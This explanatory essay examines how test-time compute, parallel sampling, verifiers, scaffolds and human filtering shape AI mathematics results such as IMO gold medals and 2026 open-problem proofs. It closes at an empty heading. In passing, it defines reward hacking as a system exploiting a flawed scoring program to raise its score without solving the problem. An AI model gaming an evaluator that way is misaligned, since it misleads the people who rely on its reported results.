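# Compute, scaffolding and human setup behind headline AI mathematics results

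## What goes into a headline AI mathematics result

Since 2024, AI companies have announced medal-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), marks on research-level test problems and, in 2026, proofs of famous open problems. Only trained people used to produce results of this kind. The headlines are short, such as the July 2025 news that an AI had won gold at the olympiad, but the process behind them has many steps. Someone chooses the problems and the form in which to give them to the model. The model works for hours or days, often in many copies at once, inside software that prompts it, tests its drafts and sends them back. A person or a program then picks the attempt to submit, graders read it, and the company decides whether to announce the result.

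These parts matter because they can change the score. Just after the 2025 contest, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that what AI can do varies by "several orders of magnitude" depending on the resources and help it gets and how people report the outcome. He asked readers to imagine a country's six students taking the olympiad under looser rules, such as having days instead of hours or getting hints from the team leader. The students would still write every solution, but a team that could not count on bronze might now reliably win gold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the full list of altered rules in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), and nearly every one has a counterpart in how developers run AI systems.

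The big announcements began in July 2024, when two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of that year's six olympiad problems, a silver-medal score. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs that build mathematical objects, and reported that it had found several objects better than any previously known. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported an olympiad score at the gold-medal threshold.

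The 2026 results concern problems that had been open. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI announced on 20 May that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often one distance can recur among points in a plane. On 8 September OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), with a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. This is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In October OpenAI released 706 further results at once. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), it claimed three more on 26 October, including part of another Millennium problem, on whether the Yang–Mills theory behind particle physics is mathematically sound.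 On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the best-known open question about prime numbers. He had found the proof working with the company's model Claude.

### The olympiad and its medals

The IMO is a yearly contest for school students. Each country may send up to six, and in 2025 there were 630 contestants from 110 countries. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a time limit of four and a half hours. Every problem is scored from 0 to 7 in whole numbers, so a perfect total is 42. Contestants work alone and may bring only writing and drawing instruments, so they can't use books, calculators or computers. They hand in a proof for each problem. The contestant's team leaders and a separate group of coordinators each mark it against an agreed scheme,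 then meet to settle the score.

A Jury of the team leaders and a chair ranks the contestants and sets the medal cutoffs so that normally no more than half of them get a medal, with golds, silvers and bronzes in a ratio of about 1:2:3. The cutoffs therefore change with the difficulty of the exam and the strength of the field. *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Ernest Davis and Marcus, 2025) gives the gold cutoff as 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. DeepMind's 28 points in 2024 missed gold by one. A system with 34 points in 2025 would also have missed it by one, despite scoring five points above the 2024 cutoff.

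Gold medals at the IMO usually go to about 8% of contestants, but in 2025 they went to 72 people, or 11%. Only 26 of them had scored more than 35. The other 46 tied on exactly 35, so the Jury could award either 26 golds or 72, and nothing in between. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) records that the Jury chose 72 golds, 104 silvers and 145 bronzes. Both AI systems also scored exactly 35, so the two companies would have announced silver for the same proofs if the Jury had chosen 26.

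Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, a preview of the International Mathematical Olympiad, called medals "a fickle metric". People and AI systems find different problems hard, but the medal cutoffs depend only on the human contestants' scores. An AI system's points, and which problems they came from, are better evidence of its ability than the colour of its medal.

### One problem, from choice to announcement

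Somebody has to choose the problems, and the choice affects the result. At the olympiad, the developer has no say: countries propose new problems, a committee draws up a shortlist, and the Jury picks six in secret. The selection can still happen to suit AI systems, and Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that it did in 2025. The five problems that both systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved (only six of the 630 contestants got full marks on it). With open problems, the developer chooses, and it can try a thousand and report only the three it solved. Announcements often leave out the denominator, which is the number of problems or attempts from which the reported successes came.

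People then give the model the problem, either in its original wording or in a form they have prepared. In 2025 the Google DeepMind system worked from the official wording. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) acknowledges that a year earlier experts first had to translate the problems into specialised languages such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and then translate the proofs back. Tao's list of changes includes a team leader who rewrites the questions in a format that the students find easier. The model may also receive hints with the question. General advice on how to approach olympiad problems is a mild form of help, but a hint written for the particular problem is much stronger, because its author may already know how the solution goes.

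Test-time compute is the computation that a trained model uses while it works on a problem. A common measure is the number of output tokens, the word fragments that the model generates, including its hidden reasoning. Clock time is a poor substitute, because a company can use more chips in the same four and a half hours. Tao compares this to a team leader who puts the students in a time-acceleration machine, so that they get months or years to work during one exam session. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the Navier–Stokes run used roughly 130 billion output tokens.

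A developer can spend that computation on one long line of thought or on many separate attempts at the same problem, called parallel sampling. People score parallel attempts in two ways that are easy to confuse. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and computing it requires someone who can recognise a correct attempt. In best-of-n, the system makes n attempts and submits one chosen by a selection rule, which can choose badly. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, compared best-of-n to several students who work independently, then meet and hand in only the best solution. Human contestants aren't allowed to do this, and she thought their scores would probably rise if they were.

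The scaffold, or harness, is software that prompts the model, runs it repeatedly, gives it tools and passes the output of one run to the next. In one common design, the generate-verify-refine loop, a model writes a proof, a checker criticises it and the model revises it. Two results reported by Davis and Marcus suggest how much scaffolding can add. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a publicly available model, averaged 13 points out of 42 on the 2025 olympiad in a test by the group MathArena. Two researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, then put the same model through a multi-step protocol and got answers to five of the six problems. They had to give it problem-specific hints on two of them, so the scaffold alone doesn't explain the whole difference.

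The checker in such a loop is a verifier, a model or program that judges whether a candidate proof or answer is correct. It can pass a wrong proof (a false accept) or throw away a correct one (a false reject). In AlphaEvolve, this role belongs to an evaluator, a scoring program that is usually written by the user and defines what counts as a better construction. If the program has a flaw, the system may learn to exploit it to raise its score without solving the intended problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Judging one's own work well also includes submitting nothing when no correct solution has been found. OpenAI's model produced no solution to the sixth problem of the 2025 IMO, and Alexander Wei of OpenAI said in a post quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that the model "knew" it did not have a correct one.

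People then decide which outputs are correct, new and worth reporting. This human filtering includes the decision to report nothing. In the last change on Tao's list, the team leader withdraws if no student has a satisfactory solution, and nobody learns that the team took part. Olympiads happen on known dates, so outsiders can at least ask who else tried. But a failed attempt on an open problem stays private unless the developer discloses it.

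### Four kinds of output and how people check them

How much work grading takes depends on what the system submits. A final-answer test asks for a number or a formula. Answers on the AIME, an American school contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a computer can quickly check them against a key. FrontierMath also grades final answers. Because the key covers only the answer, a model can get full credit for a correct answer it reached by a lucky guess or a flawed argument.

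A written proof shows the argument, but experts have to check it. IMO coordinators graded DeepMind's 2025 solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade each of its own until they agreed unanimously. Olympiad proofs are pages long and take experts hours to check. Proofs at the research frontier are harder to read, and their errors are subtler. In Riehl's experience, chatbots' arguments tend to be right on standard topics and "subtly wrong at the cutting edge".

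A computer checks every line of a Lean proof, however long it is. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long, and according to Understanding AI, independent mathematicians using several proof-checkers confirmed a day after the announcement that every step was valid. People still have to check that the statement at the top expresses the problem they had in mind. Five physicists did this for the Yang–Mills result. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they confirmed that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem, but said of the 1,147-page written proof, "we do not claim to fully understand" it. So mathematicians can have very good grounds to accept a theorem without knowing why it holds. A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Anders Hansen of the University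 of Cambridge and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match its written proof, although Hindustan Times adds that Hansen expects the code to contain a genuine solution.

A scored construction is an object whose quality a program can measure. Suppose the task is to fit as many equal balls as possible around a central ball of the same size, with each one touching it. The program confirms that no two balls overlap and counts them. Anyone can rerun this check without understanding how the system found the arrangement. But a record count proves only that the maximum is at least that high, and a proof is still needed to show that no arrangement does better.

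### Three separate questions

All of this checking helps determine whether a result is correct. It doesn't establish what produced the result or what the result shows about the model alone, though people often assume it does.

The IMO confirmed that DeepMind's answers at the 2025 olympiad were complete and correct, but Luong and Lockhart state beneath their announcement that the review did not cover the system, its processes or the underlying model. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the organisation could not validate how much compute was used, whether humans were involved, or whether the results were reproducible. Outsiders therefore know that the proofs are sound but mostly have to rely on the companies' accounts of how they were produced.

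News coverage is also inconsistent about who gets credit. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI with the Navier–Stokes proof, while the summary beneath it credits "Mathematicians at OpenAI". For the Riemann Hypothesis, Understanding AI mentioned the mathematician in the headline and Claude only in the text. Either choice is defensible when people and software both contributed, but it affects what someone who reads only the headline will think the model did.

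To learn what the model itself contributes, researchers have to vary the other inputs, for example by running the same model with and without its scaffold, or by comparing one attempt with a hundred. A fair test of two methods also has to be compute-matched, meaning both get the same amount of computation. Tao warned that without controlled tests like these, people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and human contestants.

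Mowshowitz accepted the warning but thought it changed little. He said the details matter mainly for ranking models within a fairly narrow band of ability, and argued that almost any high-school student given nearly all of Tao's concessions would still score zero. That seems right, because picking the best of a hundred attempts helps only if at least one is good. A gold medal therefore shows that the model can sometimes write such proofs, but not how often, which a user who asks once and gets one answer needs to know.

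## How repeated attempts and selection raise a score

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a correct proof of a problem each time it tries. A user who asks once will almost certainly get a wrong proof, but a developer who makes 300 separate attempts with the same model has a 95% chance of getting at least one correct proof. That proof is only useful if someone can find it among roughly 297 wrong ones.

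### From one attempt to many

The 95% comes from working out how likely it is that everything fails. If the success rate is p, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is whatever is left:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.01), the chance that it fails all 300 attempts (k = 300) is 0.99^300, or about 5%. That chance halves with every 69 additional attempts. So 300 failures in a row don't prove that the model can't solve the problem.

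In practice nobody knows p, and researchers have to estimate pass@k from the attempts they can afford. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. They made n attempts at each problem, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones, and computed

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

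where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. If one attempt in ten succeeded, for instance, exactly half of the possible groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. It is tempting to put the measured 10% into the simple formula instead, but that gives 41%, and on average this shortcut comes out too low. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for the proper estimator: the attempts must be independent draws from the model, and n should be reasonably large compared with k.

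### Why the simple formula misleads

The formula describes a single problem, but a benchmark score is an average over many. A model might have an average success rate of 1% on 100 problems. If the rate is 1% on every problem, 300 attempts at each should solve about 95 of them. If the model succeeds half the time on two problems and never on the other 98, the average is still 1%, but 300 attempts at each solve only those two.

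Real benchmarks tend to resemble the uneven case. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved competition problems from the MATH test set 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, that would put pass@10 at 96%. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that using an average p in the simple formula gives an upper bound on pass@k, which is reached only when p is the same for every problem.

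The hard problems also explain why returns diminish so slowly on a large test set. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as in the invented example. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that if enough problems have tiny success rates, the average failure rate across the set follows a power law. Each halving of the failure rate then requires multiplying the number of attempts by a constant, say four, rather than adding a constant number. They checked this on weak models solving competition problems, and on leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude, facing repeated attempts to get past their safeguards. The argument is mathematical and doesn't depend on which model makes the attempts.

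Attempts at the same problem can also fail together. Suppose the 300 attempts came in 30 batches of ten, and the attempts in each batch shared an opening step and all succeeded or all failed. They would then be equivalent to only 30 independent attempts, and the chance of a correct proof would drop from 95% to 26%. This seems to be a minor problem for plain repeated sampling. When Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of one small model, each with 256 attempts at every problem, a problem's success rate barely changed between sessions. I expect attempts to be less independent when a scaffold passes drafts from one to another, or when they all start from the same hint.

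Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B mostly got stuck on the same problems, so switching models gives limited help.

### Finding the right attempt

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score when an oracle picks the best of k attempts. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with a single attempt. With 100 attempts, it produced at least one working program for 77.5% of them. When the researchers instead chose one program without running the tests, by taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, the score was 44.5%.

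Suppose the invented example also has a verifier that passes 20% of right proofs and 1% of wrong ones. The 300 attempts contain 3 right proofs and 297 wrong ones on average, so the verifier passes about 0.6 right proofs and 3 wrong ones. Only about 17% of the proofs it accepts are right, even though it catches 99% of wrong proofs, because wrong proofs outnumber right ones by 99 to 1. If it passed only 0.01% of wrong proofs, it would let through 0.03 of them on average, and about 95% of accepted proofs would be right.

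Iyengar derives an exact formula for a system that submits a random proof from those its verifier accepts, or nothing if it accepts none. The chance of submitting a right proof is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all, multiplied by the share of accepted proofs that are right. More attempts push the first number towards 100% but leave the second where it was. For the invented example, with a verifier that always passes 20% of right proofs, the formula gives:

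| False-accept rate | Accepted proofs that are right | Right proof submitted, 300 attempts | Right proof submitted, 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 16% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 45% | 95% |
| 0 | 100% | 45% | over 99% |

Even the lax verifier raises the chance of submitting a correct proof from 1% to 16%, but 2,700 further attempts add almost nothing. More computation can't overcome the limit that a verifier's false accepts place on accuracy. The strict verifiers are limited at first by the correct proofs they reject, and a developer can make up for those by using extra computation to make more attempts.

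The ceiling also gets lower as problems get harder. If p falls from 1% to 0.1%, only 67% of the proofs accepted by the same verifier, with its 0.01% false-accept rate, are right. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, saw this effect in programming tasks, where the verifier was a set of unit tests, short checks that run the code on sample inputs. They then ran more thorough tests on the programs that had passed. The share of false accepts rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks dropped out early and left the hard ones. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer.

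Those models are now old, but newer work still finds a gap. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), models had to pick the best of their own 128 attempts at contest mathematics, puzzles and programming problems. A new method that compares candidates in small groups beat earlier ones by 2 to 7 percentage points on the mathematics and puzzles, but across six settings it fell short of pass@128 by an average of 14.3 points.

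### Votes, model verifiers and Lean

For problems with a final answer, the simplest selection rule is a majority vote, in which the system makes many attempts and submits the most common answer. This requires no verifier, but a program must be able to compare the answers. Two correct proofs of the same theorem can use different ideas and will almost never have the same text, so voting can't be used to choose between them.

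An answer can win the vote without appearing in more than half of the attempts. It only has to appear more often than any other answer, and wrong answers tend to vary. In the invented example, though, a right answer that turns up 1% of the time would win only if no wrong answer turned up more often. If one wrong answer is more common than the right one, extra attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong. Bay and Yearick measured the effect on 500 competition problems with a very small Llama model. At least one of 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts.

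A verifier trained for the task can do much better than a majority vote. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports a test on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. When the 32 attempts included both right and wrong answers, the majority vote chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the trained verifier. It is unclear how far this carries over to long proofs, because a proof has many more places where an error could go unnoticed.

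For written proofs, developers can use a language model as the verifier, either to accept or reject proofs or to score them for a best-of-n choice. Having it check each proof twice helps less if it tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the lax verifier in the example must pass a proof on two readings. If its mistakes are independent, an accepted proof is right about 80% of the time instead of 17%. If it always repeats its first mistake, the figure stays at 17%. Iyengar found that real model judges share many of their mistakes. About a third of the wrong answers to one set of competition problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. On that set, taking a majority vote among judges could even lower the share of accepted answers that were right, because it increased false accepts by a larger factor than correct ones. This did not happen on a set of science questions.

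The model that wrote the proof and the one that checks it may also make the same mistake. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using language models to prove results in economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma accepted by both would go undetected. A proof may therefore still be wrong even if a verifier looks for errors and finds none.

Lean avoids this problem. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers like Lean as oracle verifiers, the bottom row of the table. A developer can keep sampling until a proof passes, however small p is, and trust the result, provided that the formal statement is the intended one. But the model has to write the whole argument in Lean. A correct proof in ordinary mathematical language doesn't count until a person or program translates it, so p may well be lower than it would be for a written proof.

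### Clock time and total computation

A language model writes each token based on all the tokens before it. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ThreadWeaver* that this makes it hard to speed up a single chain of reasoning by adding hardware. Separate attempts, however, can run at the same time. If each of the 300 attempts in the example takes four hours, one copy of the model needs 1,200 hours, or 50 days, to finish them all. Running 300 copies in parallel takes four hours, which leaves half an hour of a 4.5-hour olympiad session for choosing a proof. Either way, the total computation is 300 times that of a single four-hour run.

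A time limit restricts the longest chain of steps that depend on each other, but not the total computation. Google DeepMind (2025) said its olympiad system used "parallel thinking" within the 4.5-hour limit, which is compatible with a wide range of total computation.

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for competitive programming in unusual detail. The system runs 16 threads at once. In each thread, the model writes a solution, judges it several times, and revises it in response to a criticism, for up to 16 rounds. A thread stops early if all the judgments are favourable. Once all threads have finished, the system submits the solution with the most favourable judgments. It breaks ties in favour of earlier rounds, because a mistaken criticism can lead the model to spoil a correct solution.

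The system's single submission was right as often as at least one of 16 plain attempts by the underlying model, so it matched the model's pass@16 score without an oracle to pick out the correct attempt. It used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem. Single solutions in the same project averaged roughly 70,000 to 100,000 tokens late in training, so 16 of them would take between one and two million. Most of the system's tokens apparently went to judging and revising.

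Whether parallel attempts are as good as one longer run depends on the task. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compared the two on school and contest mathematics with a budget of 16,000 tokens. Parallel attempts gave about 22% more accuracy than repeatedly telling the model to keep thinking. But in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which tested tasks made up of many steps that each build on the last, a vote among short attempts fell far short of one chain of reasoning of the same total length. Both tests used models that are now well behind the frontier, but the contrast makes sense, because short attempts can cover many ideas but can't finish an argument that needs more reasoning than one attempt allows. Splitting up a single argument doesn't help much either. Lian and colleagues' method lets a model work on independent parts of a solution at once, but it made the model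 only 1.14 to 1.53 times faster.

### From attempts to problems

The same arithmetic applies if a developer tries 300 different open problems once each, with a 1% chance of success on each. It should expect to solve about three, and it has a 95% chance of solving at least one. If it solves three and announces only those, its list looks the same as that of a developer who tried three problems and solved them all.

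The proofs are equally correct in both cases, and mathematicians may value them equally. But the model's expected chance of solving the next problem differs, and nobody can estimate it without knowing how many problems the model tried. Even the 1% figure is an average. The three solved problems were probably among the easier ones for the model, so its chance on a typical unsolved problem from the same collection may be far below 1%.

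When a model attempts each problem many times, its success rate can be calculated per attempt as well as per problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, made 10,000 attempts at each of a set of school and competition problems, and found many that the model could solve but rarely did. If a model succeeded once in 10,000 attempts on every one of the 300 open problems, then 300 attempts at each, with a checker that never errs, would solve about nine. The developer could truthfully report nine solved problems, with every proof verified, although 99.99% of the model's attempts had failed.

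Human filtering can hide failures in the same way. If the lax verifier screened one attempt at each of the 300 problems, it would pass three or four proofs to the experts, and most would be wrong. The experts could reject the wrong ones and leave a published list with no errors. To judge the model from that list, a reader would need to know how many problems the developer tried, how it chose them, how many attempts it made at each, and how many proofs the experts rejected. An olympiad has six problems, so a score of five out of six includes the number of problems tried, but it doesn't show how many attempts were made for each proof.

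## What developers disclosed about their olympiad medals

For most olympiad results, only the developer knows how many attempts each proof took. Its statements are first-hand evidence, but it chooses what to disclose. Google DeepMind's 2024 silver is the best-documented medal, because the company published a long paper about its system more than a year after the announcement. For the 2025 golds, outsiders mainly have short announcements, the proofs and a few interviews.

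### A silver medal that took three days

Google DeepMind used two systems in 2024. AlphaGeometry 2, which handles only geometry, solved one problem. AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem on the exam. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) disclosed that people had translated the problems into formal language and that the systems had taken up to three days, both departures from exam conditions.

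AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translated version. But *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the later paper in *Nature*, reports that each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days. If the systems had stopped when the students did, they would have scored 7 points instead of 28. DeepMind might have got the proofs sooner with more chips, so the 7 points reflect this run rather than the method's limit.

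The human translation probably mattered less. Experts put the five non-geometry problems into Lean as soon as the IMO released them, though they couldn't translate one of the combinatorics problems during the first day. The judges had told DeepMind beforehand that they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal statements, not whether it could translate the problems. In a side experiment, DeepMind's translation model correctly translated the three problems that AlphaProof solved. It translated 60% of 50 representative olympiad problems correctly on its first try, so it could easily have failed on another year's paper.

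The *Nature* paper also describes a stage that the announcement had covered in half a sentence. Four of the problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions" that meet a condition. DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model with access to Python, generate 500 candidate answers, and the right one was among them every time. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. This removed 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6, the hardest. The developers aimed for a high pass@k, the chance that at least one of k guesses is right, and tolerated hundreds of wrong guesses because Lean would never accept a proof of a wrong answer.

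### Training on the problem itself

Once it had promising answers, AlphaProof trained itself on the problem it was trying to solve. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning, and it works roughly as follows:

1. A Gemini model writes variants of the target problem in Lean, such as simpler cases, generalisations, analogous statements and lemmas that might help. It then writes further variants of the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds. In the published version, this produces hundreds of thousands of distinct variants per problem.
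2. A copy of AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove the variants and the target, and Lean checks every attempt.
3. The copy's neural network trains on the successful proofs and disproofs, which makes it better at problems of this particular kind.
4. The cycle repeats until the copy proves the target or the developers stop it.

DeepMind halted AlphaProof's general training and fixed its settings before the IMO released the problems, so nobody could tune the system to the exam. But the network continued to change while it worked on problem 6, because it trained for two or three days on a huge number of variations of that problem before proving it.

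Hubert and colleagues report that the main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. Turning about a million problems written in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements for training took another 100,000 TPU-days. They concede that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

Google DeepMind also tested how much test-time compute helps, using 258 past olympiad problems that excluded geometry. With two minutes on one chip per problem, AlphaProof solved 33.2% of them. A 12-hour search raised this to 43.7%. Problem-specific training raised it to 53.9% with an average of 50 TPU-days per problem, and to 58.3% with 500 TPU-days, which is 360,000 times the smallest budget.

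With test-time training, AlphaProof solved over 70% of the algebra and number theory problems but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, so an exam with a third combinatorics problem would probably have lowered its score.

These figures don't show how much compute the medal took, because the paper reports the number of days spent on the three contest problems but not the number of chips. If each problem had used 500 TPU-days over three days, it would have needed about 170 chips, but the real number could be far from that.

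DeepMind also disclosed less about another system, which reasoned in ordinary language. It tried this system on the same six problems in 2024 and reported only that the results "showed great promise". It gave no score, although students' olympiad scores are published even when they are low. A year later, DeepMind won gold with a natural-language system.

### OpenAI's account of its gold

OpenAI took part in 2025 outside the official process. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Noam Brown, one of the three researchers on its core team, as writing that the IMO had invited the company to a Lean version of the contest. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and Brown added that nobody had offered it a natural-language option.

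OpenAI described conditions close to those the students faced. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), its experimental model worked for two 4.5-hour sessions without internet access or other tools. The team posted the model's proofs online, some of them five or ten pages long.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown said the team had scaled up parallel computation as well as thinking time, and that this had "a multi-agent component". So the result didn't come from one long chain of thought. But Brown said the team probably couldn't go into much detail about the techniques, and it is unclear how many copies of the model ran, whether they exchanged partial results or how the system chose the proof it submitted.

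Sheryl Hsu, another member of the team, said they "threw a lot of compute at problem six" and got back "No answer". The missing proof therefore wasn't due to the system stopping early. The amount of computation could also differ between problems, so a single figure for the whole exam, even if OpenAI published one, wouldn't show how much a typical proof required.

According to the interview, the team gave the model the problems at around one in the morning, after the organisers had posted them. During the run, Hsu kept the systems stable while Alexander Wei, who led the work, read the model's partial progress. Wei also checked the results by hand before the outside graders saw them, and said he did this out of curiosity. His check could have affected the outcome only if the system produced several final proofs for a problem and he chose among them. Neither interview explicitly rules this out,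 but nothing in them suggests it.

OpenAI's graders were former medallists from outside the company and presumably competent, but OpenAI selected and paid them. The model's prose was hard to read (Wei called the style "a little atrocious"), and the researchers considered asking ChatGPT to tidy it. They published the original text instead, so anyone can check the proofs that the graders saw.

### Gemini Deep Think and Seed-Prover

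Google DeepMind's 2025 entrant was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer on hard problems. Luong and Lockhart describe its parallel thinking as exploring several possible solutions at once and combining them before answering. This goes further than best-of-n, which only picks the best of several attempts. They don't say how many solutions the model explored in parallel or how many tokens it used.

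DeepMind disclosed more than OpenAI about preparation. It gave this version of Gemini extra training on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, added general hints about olympiad problems to the instructions, and gave the model "access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions". That phrase could mean that the model learned from the solutions beforehand or that it could look at them during the exam, which human contestants can't do. Willison writes that Gemini had no tools or internet access, but this doesn't rule out the second reading, because the solutions could have been included in the prompt.

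The acknowledgements thank 50 named experts for "providing data and evaluations". The OpenAI team described its core as three people who made a final push of about two months, though they relied on colleagues' work on training and infrastructure. These numbers suggest that a lot of mathematical expertise goes into a system before anyone gives it a problem, but they provide little evidence about human help during the exam.

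ByteDance's Seed-Prover, whose approach was closer to AlphaProof's, scored 30 points in the competition. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Riehl reports that the formal systems needed specially written questions and days of computation, and that ByteDance solved four of the six problems. Four complete solutions are worth 28 points. There is no partial credit in Lean, so graders must have awarded the other two points for incomplete work. ByteDance raised the score to 35 with extended computation after the contest.

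The table compares the four results.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | Seed-Prover, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 | 35 | 35 | 30, later 35 |
| Time | 19 seconds for one problem, 2–3 days for each of the others | Two 4.5-hour sessions | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Days, and longer for 35 points |
| Attempts | 500 candidate answers; training on variants of each problem | Parallel runs, number not disclosed | Parallel thinking, number not disclosed | Extended search after the contest |
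| Tokens or chips | Disclosed for training and benchmarks, not for the contest | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | More for 35 points than for 30 |
| Choice of proof | For AlphaProof, the first proof that Lean accepts | Not disclosed | Combines solutions, method not disclosed | Lean checks formal proofs |
| Human involvement | Translation into Lean | Wei read partial work and checked the results | General hints and a curated corpus | Questions in a form the system could use |
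| Grading | Two mathematicians using IMO rules | Three hired former medallists per proof | IMO coordinators | Lean, with graders for partial credit |

### How much the official grade covered

Of the two 2025 golds, only Gemini's had an official grade. In DeepMind's announcement, IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed its score of 35 points and said the graders found the solutions clear and mostly easy to follow.

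Dolinar stated that the IMO could not validate the AI systems' methods. When The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter, asked the contest's hosts about the controversy, they referred its reporter to that statement. Official grading therefore gave Gemini an advantage over OpenAI's model only in the marking. The IMO had no more independent evidence about Gemini's computation and human help than about the OpenAI model's.

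One coordinator had doubts even about the marking. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to assess proofs on the spot. Normal coordination is slower, because coordinators work from a confidential marking scheme, hear from the team leaders and confer so that similar solutions get similar marks. According to the same account, no formal agreement or regulations governed the AI companies' participation.

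The post doesn't name the companies, so it can't show that Gemini's grade came from a conversation at a party. DeepMind says that coordinators used the same criteria as for students, and the IMO's president backed the result. Informal marking is less of a problem for complete proofs than for partial ones, where graders have to agree on the size of a gap, and all five of Gemini's counted solutions received full marks. The coordinator's account raises more concern about the general arrangements, because companies and organisers seem to have been working out the process as they went.

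The developers could have used a stricter procedure that Joseph Myers, who had helped judge DeepMind's 2024 proofs, outlined before the contest in a discussion among the Lean community (2025). He proposed that coordinators who had marked students' work on a problem also mark the AI's work on it. If the AI made several attempts, the AI itself would have to select which ones the coordinators read, subject to length limits like those on human work. Myers specifically wanted to exclude a system that makes 100 attempts and leaves people to find the best one.

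OpenAI's result doesn't meet the first of these conditions, because OpenAI used its own graders. Gemini's does if DeepMind's account of the grading is right. Both companies describe a model that does its own reasoning, but neither publishes a record of all the attempts and how the system chose between them. An observer in the room, or a complete log given to the IMO, could have settled whether the results meet the second condition.

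### Did the systems follow the same rules?

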